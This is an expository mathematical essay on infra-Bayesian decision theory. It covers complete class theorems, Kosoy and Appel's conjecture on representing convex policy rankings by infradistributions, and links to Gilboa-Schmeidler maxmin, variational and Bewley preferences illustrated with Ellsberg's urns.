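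Conversely, a dominated policy can't be the only best one, because every infradistribution assigns the policy that dominates it at least as high a value. A policy is therefore uniquely best under some infradistribution exactly when it is undominated. Unlike the classical theorem, this result doesn't need a full-support condition.

The theorem covers some policies that no prior can justify. In the example from *Complete Class*, the actions are worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), and no prior makes the third optimal. Dividing by ten puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Both constants are then zero, because (0.2, 0.2) has the same payoff in each state, and h is an action's lowest payoff. The third action has a value of 0.2, and the other two have 0.1.

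Wald's theorem avoids this case by letting the agent toss a coin, which gives it (5.5, 5.5). In infra-Bayesianism, a coin is part of the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa have the agent request bits from a random number generator and act on them, without assuming that the generator works. If it works in every state, acting on the first bit is another deterministic policy, and it dominates (2, 2). But suppose there is also a state that has the same payoffs as state one, and in which the generator always returns the bit that leads to the first action. Relying on the generator yields only 1 in that state, so (2, 2) is undominated again.

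The theorem needs the constants in the a-measures, because credal sets alone can't make every undominated policy optimal. Consider the payoff vectors (0.1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6), none of which dominates another. In all three, the payoff in state two is at least as high as in state one, so the member of a credal set that makes state one most probable gives each vector its worst-case expected value. The credal set therefore ranks the three vectors as that single prior would. No prior makes (0.2, 0.6) optimal, because an even mixture of the other two gives (0.3, 0.75), which is better in both states. The theorem's infradistribution gives (x, y) a value of min(x + 0.4, y), which is 0.6 for (0.2, 0.6) and 0.5 for each of the others.

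The constant of 0.4 for state one makes up the difference between the two payoffs of (0.2, 0.6). More generally, the constants compensate for the policy's low payoffs, so they are derived from the policy they are supposed to justify. The theorem shows that infradistributions are flexible enough to fit any undominated choice. It doesn't show that the agent had such a belief before choosing, or that anyone who knew only the facts of the problem would arrive at it.

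### Why a ranking can need more than one prior

No prior fits the maximin agent's ranking in the four-policy example, and three policies are enough to produce the same problem. Take the payoff vectors

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose the agent prefers C to A and is indifferent between A and B. If p is the probability of state one, A has an expected payoff of p and B has 1 − p. Indifference requires p to be 1/2, but then C also has an expected payoff of 1/2 and ties with A, so no single prior fits the ranking.

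For the credal set in which p ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, the worst-case expected values of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so maximizing worst-case expected value selects C.

The example also works without the indifference. Suppose the agent ranks C first, A second and B third. No prior can produce this ranking, because C is an even mixture of A and B, so its expected payoff is always the average of theirs and can't exceed both. The infradistribution min(x, y + 0.2) does produce it, with values of 0.5 for C, 0.2 for A and 0 for B.

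Wald's theorem still applies to the choice of C, which is optimal under a prior of 1/2, tied with A and B.

The agent that ranks C, A, B doesn't choose a dominated policy either, even though no prior reproduces its ranking. It is a small example in support of the post *There are no coherence theorems*, which argues that none of the theorems usually cited in support of expected utility states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

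### The conjecture about whole rankings

Kosoy and Appel's conjecture concerns a total order of the policies, meaning that the agent can compare any two, its comparisons are transitive, and no two policies with different payoff vectors tie. The order must have what they call the convexity property, which requires a policy to rank above a policy π if it equals or dominates some mixture of policies that rank above π. These mixtures are points in the space of payoff vectors, and the agent need not be able to carry them out.

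The property is equivalent to saying that no policy equals or dominates a mixture of policies that rank above it. This is the special case where the policy ranked at or below π is π itself. It implies the general property because policies that rank above π also rank above every policy at or below π, so the special case already rules out any of those lower policies equaling or dominating a mixture of them.

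The conjecture is that for every such ranking, some infradistribution over the states gives higher-ranked policies higher values. Kosoy and Appel note that one could read this infradistribution as a causal hypothesis without Nirvana, since each a-measure describes an ordinary environment formed by a mixture of states.

Every ranking that comes from an infradistribution has the convexity property. Because h is concave, a mixture's value is at least the average of the values of the policies in it, so a mixture of policies better than π has a higher value than π. Because h is monotone, any policy that dominates the mixture also has a higher value than π.

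Kosoy and Appel planned to prove the theorem by constructing a function from its contours. For each rank, the vectors that match or dominate mixtures of policies at that rank or above form a convex region, and these regions are nested. Assigning a height to the edge of each region and interpolating gives a quasiconcave function, meaning the points above any given height form a convex set. But an infradistribution needs a concave function, which is a stronger requirement. For example, x² is quasiconcave for positive x but not concave.

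Changing the heights doesn't affect the ranking, and with the right heights the function may become concave. For example, taking the square root of each height turns x² into x. Kosoy and Appel looked for a general guarantee in the literature on concave utility and found a list of conditions, but they could not verify one of them. They therefore left the statement as a conjecture and proved the theorem about one policy instead.

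### A proof for finitely many policies

Those conditions apply to rankings of infinitely many points, but an agent with finitely many actions and observations has only finitely many deterministic policies. In economics, Richter and Wong's *Concave utility on finite sets* (2004) had already determined exactly when a preference on a finite set has a concave utility function, and Kannai's *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (2005) had constructed such functions directly for convex preferences. A similar construction proves the conjecture.

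Number the policies 1 to N from worst to best, and write f₁, …, f_N for their payoff vectors.

1. For each policy k below the top, take all vectors that equal or dominate a mixture of the policies above k. They form a closed convex set, and f_k lies outside it by the convexity property. A hyperplane strictly separates f_k from the set. Its weights can't be negative, for the same reason as in Wald's theorem, so dividing them by their total gives a prior p_k. Every policy above k has a higher expected payoff under p_k than policy k does. Let δ be the smallest of these differences over all k. For the top policy, any prior will do.

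2. Choose a value c_k for each policy, with higher values for better policies. Let E_k stand for the expected payoff under p_k, and define a plane by c_k + λ_k(E_k(f) − E_k(f_k)). Let h(f) be the height of the lowest plane at f.

3. Plane k has height c_k at f_k. So h gives every policy its chosen value if no plane passes below another policy's value. For policies better than k, it is enough that λ_kδ ≥ c_N − c_k. For policies worse than k, it is enough that λ_k ≤ c_k − c_{k−1}, because no two expected payoffs differ by more than 1. Both conditions hold if we set λ_k = c_k − c_{k−1} and make each step between values δ/2 times the step before. The lowest policy has nothing below it, so λ₁ can be as large as necessary.

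4. As a minimum of finitely many planes that rise in the right directions, h is monotone, concave and Lipschitz. Every λ_k is positive, so h(1) is greater than h(0), and normalising h gives an infradistribution.

The ranking C, A, B places policy B last. A prior that makes state one certain gives B a payoff of 0 and gives the other two policies more. A prior that makes state two certain gives A a payoff of 0 and C a payoff of 0.5. The planes x and y + 0.2 use these two priors, and their minimum ranks C first, so no third plane is needed to put C on top.

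The first step gives each policy a prior under which every higher-ranked policy does better. If the same prior worked for every policy, the agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but an infradistribution allows the prior to change from one rank to the next.

If the ranking contains ties, the condition has to be slightly stronger. No policy may equal or dominate a mixture of policies that are all at least as good as it is and include one that is strictly better. Suppose C lies halfway between A and B, and the agent prefers B to C but is indifferent between C and A. A concave h would have to give C at least the average of the values of A and B, which is more than the value of A. Indifference requires A and C to have the same value, so no infradistribution reproduces this ranking, although a quasiconcave function does.

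Quah and Tang (2026) prove a similar result in *Revealed Convex Preference* for preferences over information structures, which are sources of evidence that an agent might consult. A preference is convex if a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse of them. They assume only that a finite number of strict comparisons fit some convex preference that never ranks a less informative source above a more informative one. They prove that the comparisons then also fit an agent that values each source by its lowest usefulness across finitely many decision problems, which is again a concave worst-case rule.

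### Rankings that no concave function represents

With infinitely many options, convexity no longer guarantees that an ordering has a concave representation, as Bruno de Finetti pointed out in 1949. Werner Fenchel studied the problem in the 1950s, and in 1977 Yakar Kannai characterised the orderings that do have one. Hosoya (2021) writes in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* that Kannai's conditions are too complicated to interpret in economic terms, and that it is hard even mathematically to tell whether a given preference satisfies them.

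For an example of what goes wrong, suppose an agent ranks every payoff vector (x, y) in the unit square by the ratio

(1 + y)/(2 − x).

The ranking is continuous, and raising either payoff improves a vector's rank. The vectors with a ratio of at least c lie on one side of a straight line, so they form a convex set. But the lines that connect tied vectors aren't parallel. They all pass through the point (2, −1) outside the square and spread apart towards the left. The vertical gap between two neighbouring lines is therefore 7/5 as large at x = 1/4 as at x = 3/4. (Both lines need to cross this whole strip inside the square, as they do for ratios between 0.9 and 1.1.)

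Suppose a concave function h represented this ranking. Take a supporting plane that touches the graph of h above the midpoint of one of the lines within the strip. Since h is constant along the line, the plane would pass below h on one side if it tilted along the line. The plane therefore has the same height as h along the whole line. We call the plane's slope in the vertical direction the steepness of h at that line.

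For two neighbouring lines, going up from the lower line raises h by at most the lower line's steepness times the gap at the right, where the gap is small. Going down from the upper line lowers h by at least the upper line's steepness times the gap at the left, where the gap is large. The rise and the fall are equal, so the upper line's steepness is at most 5/7 of the lower line's.

This holds however close together the lines are. Each extra line we insert between the same two makes the steepness fall by another factor of 5/7. Since we can insert as many as we like, the steepness must be zero at the upper line, so h can't rise any further, even though better vectors remain. So no concave function represents the ranking, and no infradistribution does either. Roughly, the condition that Kosoy and Appel couldn't verify limits how much the logarithm of the slope can vary, and in this example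 it varies without limit.

The theorem for finite problems avoids this difficulty because the steepness has to fall only a finite number of times. If the agent ranks just the two ends and the midpoint of each of eleven such lines, an infradistribution fits, but its steepness falls by a factor of at least about 29 from the bottom line to the top. With 101 lines, the factor is more than 10¹⁴. The values of the best policies bunch together, and as the number of policies grows, there may be no infradistribution in the limit.

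Economists can also drop concavity. *Convex Preferences under Risk* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) characterises all complete, transitive and convex preferences over lotteries, and finds that they correspond to a pessimistic criterion used by someone who is unsure how to evaluate consequences or what their future tastes will be. So convexity leads to a form of caution even when it doesn't produce an infradistribution.

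### Which rankings does the result exclude?

The three policies A, B and C have six possible rankings without ties.

| Place of C | Number of rankings | Single prior | Infradistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| between A and B | 2 | yes | yes |
| first | 2 | no | yes |
| last | 2 | no | no |

An agent that ranks C last prefers either gamble to their average. It might follow the maximax rule, which values a policy by its highest payoff in any state. That rule gives A and B a value of 1 and C a value of 0.5. The convexity property excludes agents that seek out Knightian uncertainty in this way. This assumption about the agent's attitude goes further than requiring it not to choose dominated policies.

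How many rankings the property excludes depends on the options. A ranking can violate it only if some policy equals or dominates a mixture of other policies. None of the actions worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2) does, so all six rankings of them fit some infradistribution. Watching the agent rank these three actions could therefore never refute the hypothesis that it has an infra-Bayesian belief. Adding a policy that tosses a coin between the first two actions, worth (5.5, 5.5), would exclude some rankings, because this policy can't rank below (2, 2) or below both of the actions it mixes.

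Infradistributions can also reproduce minimax regret, a well-known alternative to the maximin rule. In each state, a policy's regret is the gap between its payoff and the highest payoff of any available policy in that state. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This differs from the regret of a learning agent, which is measured over many rounds. Suppose two options have payoffs (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) across two states. Their largest regrets are 0.1 and 0.9, so minimax regret picks the first, while the simplest maximin rule picks the second. If x and y are the payoffs in the two states, the infradistribution min(x, y + 0.9) gives the options values of 0.9 and 0.1, so it ranks them as minimax regret does.

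If (0, 1) also becomes available, the best payoff in each state is 1. The largest shortfall is now 1 for (1, 0) and still 0.9 for (0.1, 0.1), so minimax regret now ranks (0.1, 0.1) above (1, 0). The new ranking fits the infradistribution min(x, y), but no infradistribution fits both the old and new rankings, because they put these two policies in opposite orders. The conjecture is about one set of policies at a time. An agent that keeps a fixed belief from one problem to another must also keep its ranking of the existing options whenever a new one is added.

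For a complete ranking, an observer can test the convexity property by solving one linear program per policy to check whether it equals or dominates a mixture of the policies ranked above it. Observers usually know only some of an agent's comparisons. For that case, Quah and Tang give a condition that holds exactly when the known comparisons fit some convex preference. Checking the condition for every group of options would take exponentially many steps, but they prove that checking a shrinking sequence of groups is enough. The number of checks is then at most the number of options that the agent strictly prefers to some other option.

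Convexity adds no restriction in some situations, such as when a shopper chooses from ordinary budgets with fixed prices. If some preference that always favours having more goods explains the shopper's choices, then a convex preference explains them too. This also holds for infinitely many observations and for budgets with nonlinear prices, as long as the unaffordable bundles form a convex set. In these settings, no pattern of choices could distinguish an agent with convex preferences from any other consistent agent.

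### What if the utilities are free?

Kosoy and Appel take the payoffs as given, as Wald did. If an observer may choose them after seeing the agent's ranking, the theorem becomes nearly trivial. For example, if the agent ranks N actions and observes nothing before it acts, the observer can give the worst action a payoff of 1/N in every state, the next one 2/N, and so on up to 1. Expected payoff then reproduces the ranking under every prior, so sets of measures are unnecessary.

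Some restrictions remain when the agent observes something first, because different policies then share some of their actions. Suppose the agent sees which of two states it is in and can do a or b in each. It prefers doing a in both states to doing b in state one and a in state two. It also prefers doing b in both states to doing a in state one and b in state two. The first preference requires a to have a higher payoff than b in state one, and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of payoffs makes this ranking fit an infradistribution.

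An observer can usually vary the utilities assigned to outcomes, within limits. Suppose A pays a large prize in state one and nothing in state two, B does the reverse, and C pays a medium prize in both. The argument that no single prior explains ranking C first assumed that the medium prize has a utility of exactly 0.5. If its utility is 0.6, a prior of 1/2 on each state gives A, B and C expected utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser prefers C. The agent's choice could then reflect risk aversion rather than Knightian uncertainty.

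Replacing C with a gamble that wins the large prize on the toss of a fair coin would separate these explanations. The only outcomes are then the large prize and nothing, with utilities that can be set to 1 and 0. If the agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds, C has a utility of 0.5 in each state. A preference for C over both A and B is then evidence against a single prior, however much the agent values medium prizes.

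Choices can leave utilities undetermined even when the observer knows the agent's probabilities. *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* (2023) studies investors who don't diversify. If such an investor's choices fit a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser that gives every state a positive probability, they also fit a risk-neutral one and a risk-seeking one with the same beliefs. The result covers only this kind of choice, but it shows why an observer needs independent evidence about utilities before drawing conclusions about beliefs.

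### Is the belief unique?

Even with fixed payoffs, a ranking of finitely many policies almost never determines the agent's belief. For example, the infradistribution min(x, y + t) ranks C first, A second and B third for every t between 0 and 1/2. If the agent is instead indifferent between A and B, every credal set from 1/2 − d to 1/2 + d with 0 < d ≤ 1/2 fits, including the one from 1/4 to 3/4. We can therefore infer from the ranking that the agent is uncertain about the probability, but not how uncertain it is.

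Observing more comparisons narrows the possibilities, but for general infradistributions even a complete ranking of all payoff functions isn't enough. Take any infradistribution h and replace each value h(f) by

2h(f) − h(f)².

The new function is still monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, so it is an infradistribution. It ranks all payoff functions exactly as h does, because 2z − z² increases with z between 0 and 1. This holds even if h comes from a single probability distribution, so an agent that ranks options by their expected payoff might have either a classical or a non-classical belief.

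The two beliefs can lead to different choices once the agent mixes either one with another hypothesis. Suppose the first hypothesis gives policies π and ρ values of 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.3. With a weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis, π is worth 0.55 and ρ is worth 0.6, so the agent picks ρ. If we transform the first hypothesis's values to 0.75 and 0.99, the averages become 0.675 for π and 0.645 for ρ, so the agent picks π. A representing belief can therefore match all the agent's choices under one hypothesis but predict the wrong choice when the agent has several hypotheses.

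For credal sets, a complete ranking does determine the belief. Under a credal set, a guaranteed payoff of c has value c. So if the agent is indifferent between f and a guaranteed payoff of c, then h(f) = c, and by the duality theorem the values of all payoff functions determine the set. But the ranking can't show that the agent's belief is a credal set, since the transformed version of h gives the same ranking.

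One might pick out a single belief by convention, using what the economist Gérard Debreu defined as a least concave utility function. Every other concave function with the same ranking is an increasing concave transformation of it. When an agent ranks all payoff functions by their expected payoff under one prior, the least concave function is that expected payoff, so the convention selects the classical belief. Hosoya notes that Epstein and Zhang connected Debreu's ordering of concave functions to aversion to uncertainty. This connection makes the least concave function a natural choice for a belief that attributes no more caution to the agent than necessary.

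But the conjecture is about finite sets of policies, where Kannai found the concept problematic. Microsoft Research's *Concave utility functions on finite sets* (2005), the abstract of a talk, states that least concave functions do not exist in general on such sets. For example, when the ranking is C, A, B, the function min(x, y + t) gives C, A and B values of 0.5, t and 0. Lowering t makes the function less concave in Debreu's sense, because an increasing concave transformation that leaves 0 and 0.5 fixed can raise the value of A but not lower it. But t has to stay above zero for A to rank above B, so there is no smallest t.

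## Which axioms on preferences lead to worst-case expected utility?

A ranking of finitely many policies is rarely enough to determine what the agent believes. Economists usually start with a ranking of all conceivable options, including lotteries with known odds. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) found axioms under which such a ranking determines a utility function and a unique credal set, and options are ranked by their worst-case expected utility over that set. The paper, published in a journal in 1989, begins with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment.

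### Ellsberg's two urns

Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject doesn't know how many there are of each. Someone draws one ball from each urn. The subject bets on a colour from one of the urns, and the bet pays $100 if the ball from that urn has that colour. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

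No probability for urn B fits this pattern. The probabilities of black and red add up to one, so at least one of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 or more, which makes it at least as good as a bet on urn A.

The pattern violates the independence axiom. Let f be the bet on black from urn B and g the bet on red from urn B. Let ½f + ½g be the mixture in which a fair coin decides which bet the subject holds. The mixture wins with probability 1/2 whatever the colour of the ball, so it is as good as a bet on urn A. The subject is indifferent between f and g. By independence, mixing each of them equally with g shouldn't change that, so ½f + ½g should be as good as ½g + ½g, which is g. But the subject prefers the bet on urn A to g.

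A credal set explains this pattern. If it allows any chance of red from urn B between ½ − t and ½ + t, and utility is linear in money, the worst-case value of either bet on urn B is $100 × (½ − t), as Kosoy calculates. The bets on urn A are worth $50 each. A subject who values the bets on urn B at $40 each has t = 0.1.

### The axioms

The theorem uses a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. To mix two acts, one mixes their lotteries state by state, as with f and g above. Write f ≽ g if the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g if it strictly prefers f, and f ~ g if it is indifferent. The axioms hold for all acts f, g and h and all weights α strictly between 0 and 1:

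- Weak order: either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
- Certainty-independence: for every constant act c, f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)c ≻ αg + (1 − α)c.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

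Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a preference satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a nonempty closed convex set C of priors such that

f ≽ g if and only if min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)],

where each minimum is over all p in C. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The set C is unique if the sixth axiom holds too. Without that axiom, u is constant and any set will do.

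Full independence would allow c to be any act, and with the other axioms it would reduce C to a single prior. Restricting c to constants lets preferences change when mixing provides a hedge, as when a bet on red is mixed with a bet on black. A constant act is equally good in every state, so it can't hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that a mixture with a constant is easier to visualise, so someone who prefers f to g is less likely to reverse that preference after mixing.

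Uncertainty aversion requires that hedging never hurt, but not that it help, so expected-utility maximisers also satisfy it. It rules out a subject who prefers betting on urn B, and it resembles the convexity property in Kosoy and Appel's conjecture.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

The proof starts with constant acts, for which certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity imply that every act f is as good as some constant act, called its certainty equivalent. We define the value of f as the utility of that constant act. Monotonicity also implies that this value depends only on the vector a, which lists the utility of f in each state, so we can write the value as I(a).

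Certainty-independence implies that I(αa) = αI(a) and that I(a + k) = I(a) + k for any constant k. To prove the first equation, let y be the certainty equivalent of f, and mix both with a lottery of utility zero. The equation follows because the mixtures are still equally good. Mixing with other constants proves the second equation in the same way.

For urn B, these two rules nearly determine the value of every act. Let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and suppose each bet on urn B is as good as a 40% chance of $100. An act with utilities x on black and y on red, where x ≥ y, is equivalent to a guaranteed y plus x − y units of the bet on black. Its value is therefore y + 0.4(x − y) = 0.4x + 0.6y. If y is larger, the value is 0.6x + 0.4y. In both cases, the value is the lowest expected utility as the chance of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

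If each bet had been as good as a 60% chance, the same steps would have produced the highest expected utility over that range. Uncertainty aversion rules this out, because an equal mixture of the two bets has a value of only 0.5.

In general, uncertainty aversion makes I concave. If I(a) = I(b), the axiom directly implies that an equal mixture of a and b is worth at least as much as either. If I(a) is larger, add the constant k = I(a) − I(b) to b. The two values are now equal, so

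I(½a + ½b + ½k) ≥ I(a) = ½I(a) + ½I(b) + ½k.

Subtracting ½k from both sides gives the inequality for a concave function. This step doesn't work for the rankings in Kosoy and Appel's conjecture, because adding constants may change those rankings.

The priors come from separating hyperplanes. Take a vector b with I(b) > 0, and let D₁ be the set of all vectors a with I(a) > 1. Let D₂ be the smallest convex set that contains all vectors with no entry above 1 and all vectors that nowhere exceed b/I(b). The rules for I imply that no vector in D₂ has a value above 1, so a hyperplane separates D₂ from D₁. The hyperplane's weights, scaled to sum to 1, form a prior. Under this prior, b has an expected utility of exactly I(b), and every other vector a has an expected utility of at least I(a). C consists of these priors for all such b, together with their mixtures and limits. If I(b) isn't positive,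 adding a large enough constant to b makes it positive, so the same argument applies.

To show that the set of priors is unique, suppose two different sets represented the same preference. Some prior would belong to one set but not the other, and a hyperplane separating that prior from the other set would yield an act f with a different worst-case value under each set. A different constant act would then be as good as f under each set, so the two sets could not represent the same preference.

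The set C can hold more information than a list of the lowest probabilities for events, which is roughly what Schmeidler's earlier theory of non-additive probabilities used. Suppose C is the segment between the priors (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on three states. The prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) isn't on the segment, yet it gives every event at least its lowest probability in C. An act with utilities (1, 0, 0.5) has a worst-case expected utility of 0.45 over C, but its expected utility under (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is 0.4.

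The theorem relies on lotteries with known odds, which Savage's acts don't involve. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later axiomatised the same rule for Savage's acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler mostly read C as a belief, but note that it could also be the set of distributions a statistical problem leaves possible. Their rule is then Wald's minimax criterion, which Wald considered reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. The axioms don't require C to contain every distribution the problem leaves possible, so Wald's criterion needs this as a further assumption.

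### Matching these preferences to infra-Bayesian beliefs

Kosoy notes that a credal set is what economists call a non-unique prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences therefore correspond to crisp infradistributions, and the properties of I confirm this. The functional I is monotone and concave, gives the constant 1 a value of 1, and satisfies I(c + αa) = c + αI(a), the rule that defines a crisp infradistribution.

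The match is exact when there are finitely many states. It can fail when there are infinitely many, because Gilboa and Schmeidler allow priors that are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many disjoint events needn't add up to the probability of their union. This makes no difference to the value of continuous payoff functions on a compact space. It does matter on the natural numbers, where their axioms permit complete ignorance but the definition of an infradistribution excludes it.

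The matches for wider classes of preferences are derivations from the published definitions. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise agents that value an act at

min over p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)),

where c(p) ≥ 0 is a cost attached to the prior p. A high cost makes a prior less likely to be the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the special case in which the cost is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

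These variational preferences satisfy a weaker form of certainty-independence. If f is at least as good as g when both are mixed with a constant, it must remain so when a different constant is used with the same weight α, but the ranking may change if α changes. The agent's caution can therefore depend on how much is at stake.

A cost function c gives an infradistribution, which consists of all a-measures with λ = 1, a distribution p, and a constant b of at least c(p). Minimising value over this set gives the variational formula. Maccheroni and colleagues require c to be convex, which makes the set convex; to have a minimum of zero, which makes it normalised; and to be lower semicontinuous (it never jumps upwards in the limit), which makes it closed. Conversely, each C-additive infradistribution gives a cost function, which assigns to each distribution the smallest b that occurs with it.

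The C-additive example min(x, y + 1/4) has the cost function c(p) = (1 − p)/4, where p is the chance of heads. Halving the payoffs (1, 0) leaves their value at 0.25, so the agent prefers a certain 0.3 to (1, 0) but prefers (0.5, 0) to a certain 0.15. Certainty-independence doesn't allow this reversal, but the weaker axiom does, because halving the payoffs changes the weight.

Another special case is the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which economists use widely in macroeconomics and finance. The agent has a reference distribution q that it doesn't fully trust, and c(p) is a positive number θ times the relative entropy of p from q, a standard measure of how far p departs from q. With a fair reference coin and θ = 1, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth about 0.38. Halving the payoff to 0.5 reduces the bet's value to about 0.22, which is more than half of 0.38.

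The cost function isn't always unique. In *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014) show that when utility is bounded, the cost functions that represent a given preference range from a lowest one, c*, to a highest one, d*. They interpret c* as the agent's attitude to uncertainty and d* as the uncertainty it perceives. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and the coin whose chance of heads p is between 1/3 and 2/3, both functions are zero when p is in the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. Outside that interval, d* is infinite, while c* is the distance from p to the interval.

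The same freedom led Kosoy and Appel to use signed measures. c* assigns a cost of 1/3 to the distribution that makes tails certain. The a-measure with that distribution and a constant of 1/3 equals the a-measure with p = 1/3 and no constant, plus an sa-measure, so upper completion adds the first a-measure to the set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find that only one cost function fits when utility is unbounded, as payoffs are in the later version of infra-Bayesianism.

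If λ can vary too, the agent may violate even the weaker independence axiom. An agent that values payoffs (x, y) at min(x, 2y) prefers a certain 0.45 to (0.8, 0.2), but adding 0.1 to every payoff reverses the preference. Independence can fail even for lotteries with known odds. Under the a-measures (2μ, 0) and (0, 1), certain payoffs of 0.5 and 1 are equally good, but mixing each equally with 0 gives lotteries worth 0.5 and 1.

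| Preference | Independence holds for mixtures with | a-measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | any act | one distribution, λ = 1, b = 0 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | constants | λ = 1, b = 0 |
| Variational | constants, if the weight stays fixed | λ = 1, b = c(p) |
| General infradistribution | no general guarantee | any λ and b that satisfy normalisation |

General infradistributions still satisfy weak order, continuity, monotonicity, uncertainty aversion and non-degeneracy, but those axioms don't characterise them. The ranking by (1 + y)/(2 − x) in the last section satisfies all five, but no infradistribution represents it.

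Infra-Bayesian agents need the wider classes because of updating. The updated belief in the coin game, min(x + 0.5, y), is a variational preference that adds 0.5 to the expected value under COPY. The scales are equal only because both environments gave heads the same probability. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8, and the agent would have got nothing had the observation not occurred, the updated scales are 1 and 4. An agent can therefore satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms before an observation and violate them afterwards, while still following its original plan.

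### Leaving some options unranked

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the assumption that the agent can compare any two acts and weaken independence. In 1986, Truman Bewley instead kept independence and dropped the assumption that any two acts can be compared. His agent also has a set of priors, but it prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. This ranking leaves many pairs of acts unranked, but it satisfies full independence because mixing both acts with a third doesn't change which one has the higher expected utility under each prior.

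Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, set out in a 1991 book, also permits indecision. Walley interprets the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price the agent is committed to paying for it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which the agent is committed to selling it. If the agent's probability of heads ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, it will buy a bet that pays 1 on heads for less than 1/3 and sell it for more than 2/3, but it needn't do either at prices in between.

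Schmeidler was among the prominent doubters of completeness. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes him as calling it "the most restrictive and demanding assumption" behind his own characterisation of the maximin criterion. But Bewley's rule, which drops completeness, can't by itself explain the typical choice in Ellsberg's example. If the chance of black from urn B is between 0.4 and 0.6, Bewley's agent can't rank a bet on urn B against a bet on urn A, which wins with probability 0.5, whereas the typical subject definitely prefers urn A.

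An agent that has to act also needs some way to choose between unranked options. In the four-policy example, where the probability of state one is between 1/3 and 2/3, Bewley's rule eliminates only (0.4, 0.4), because each of the other three policies is best under some prior in the range. The maximin rule picks (0.6, 0.6).

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives both rankings from one set of priors. Choosing f over g is objectively rational if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior, and subjectively rational if f's worst-case expected utility is at least as high as g's. The connection is easiest to see when g is a certain payoff, because the worst-case value of f is the largest certain payoff that f at least matches under every prior. A maximin agent therefore takes the gamble if it is better under every prior, and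 takes the certain payoff if the gamble is worse under even one.

Bewley's ranking can also be completed in other ways. According to Bardier and colleagues, Frick and coauthors showed in 2022 that completions of a certain regular kind rank acts by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities. The need to choose is therefore not enough to justify looking only at the worst case without a further argument for caution.

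Bardier and colleagues propose a ranking that is incomplete but orders more pairs of options than Bewley's. Their agent prefers f to g if f's worst-case and best-case expected utilities are both higher than g's. For the same coin, (1, 0) has an expected utility between 1/3 and 2/3, and (0, 0.9) between 0.3 and 0.6, so their agent prefers (1, 0). Bewley's agent can't rank the two, because (0, 0.9) is better when heads has a chance of 1/3.

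### Is the set of priors what the agent believes?

Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, shows that preferences alone don't support reading C as the agent's belief and the minimum as its attitude to uncertainty, even though C is unique. His example is another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue".

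A maximin agent has these preferences if its set P contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and green has probability between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on green is then worth 1/6, less than the 1/3 for red. A bet on "green or blue" is worth 2/3, more than the 1/2 for "red or blue".

Another agent has a larger set, Q, in which green can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and it gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case a weight of 1/4. It values a bet on green at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, as before. The two agents give every act the same value, so we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it has the narrower set and looks only at the worst case, or has the wider set and is less pessimistic.

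Q arguably describes what the subject knows better than P does. It contains every possible composition of the urn, from 0 to 60 green balls. P allows only 15 to 45, though nobody has told the subject there are at least 15 green balls.

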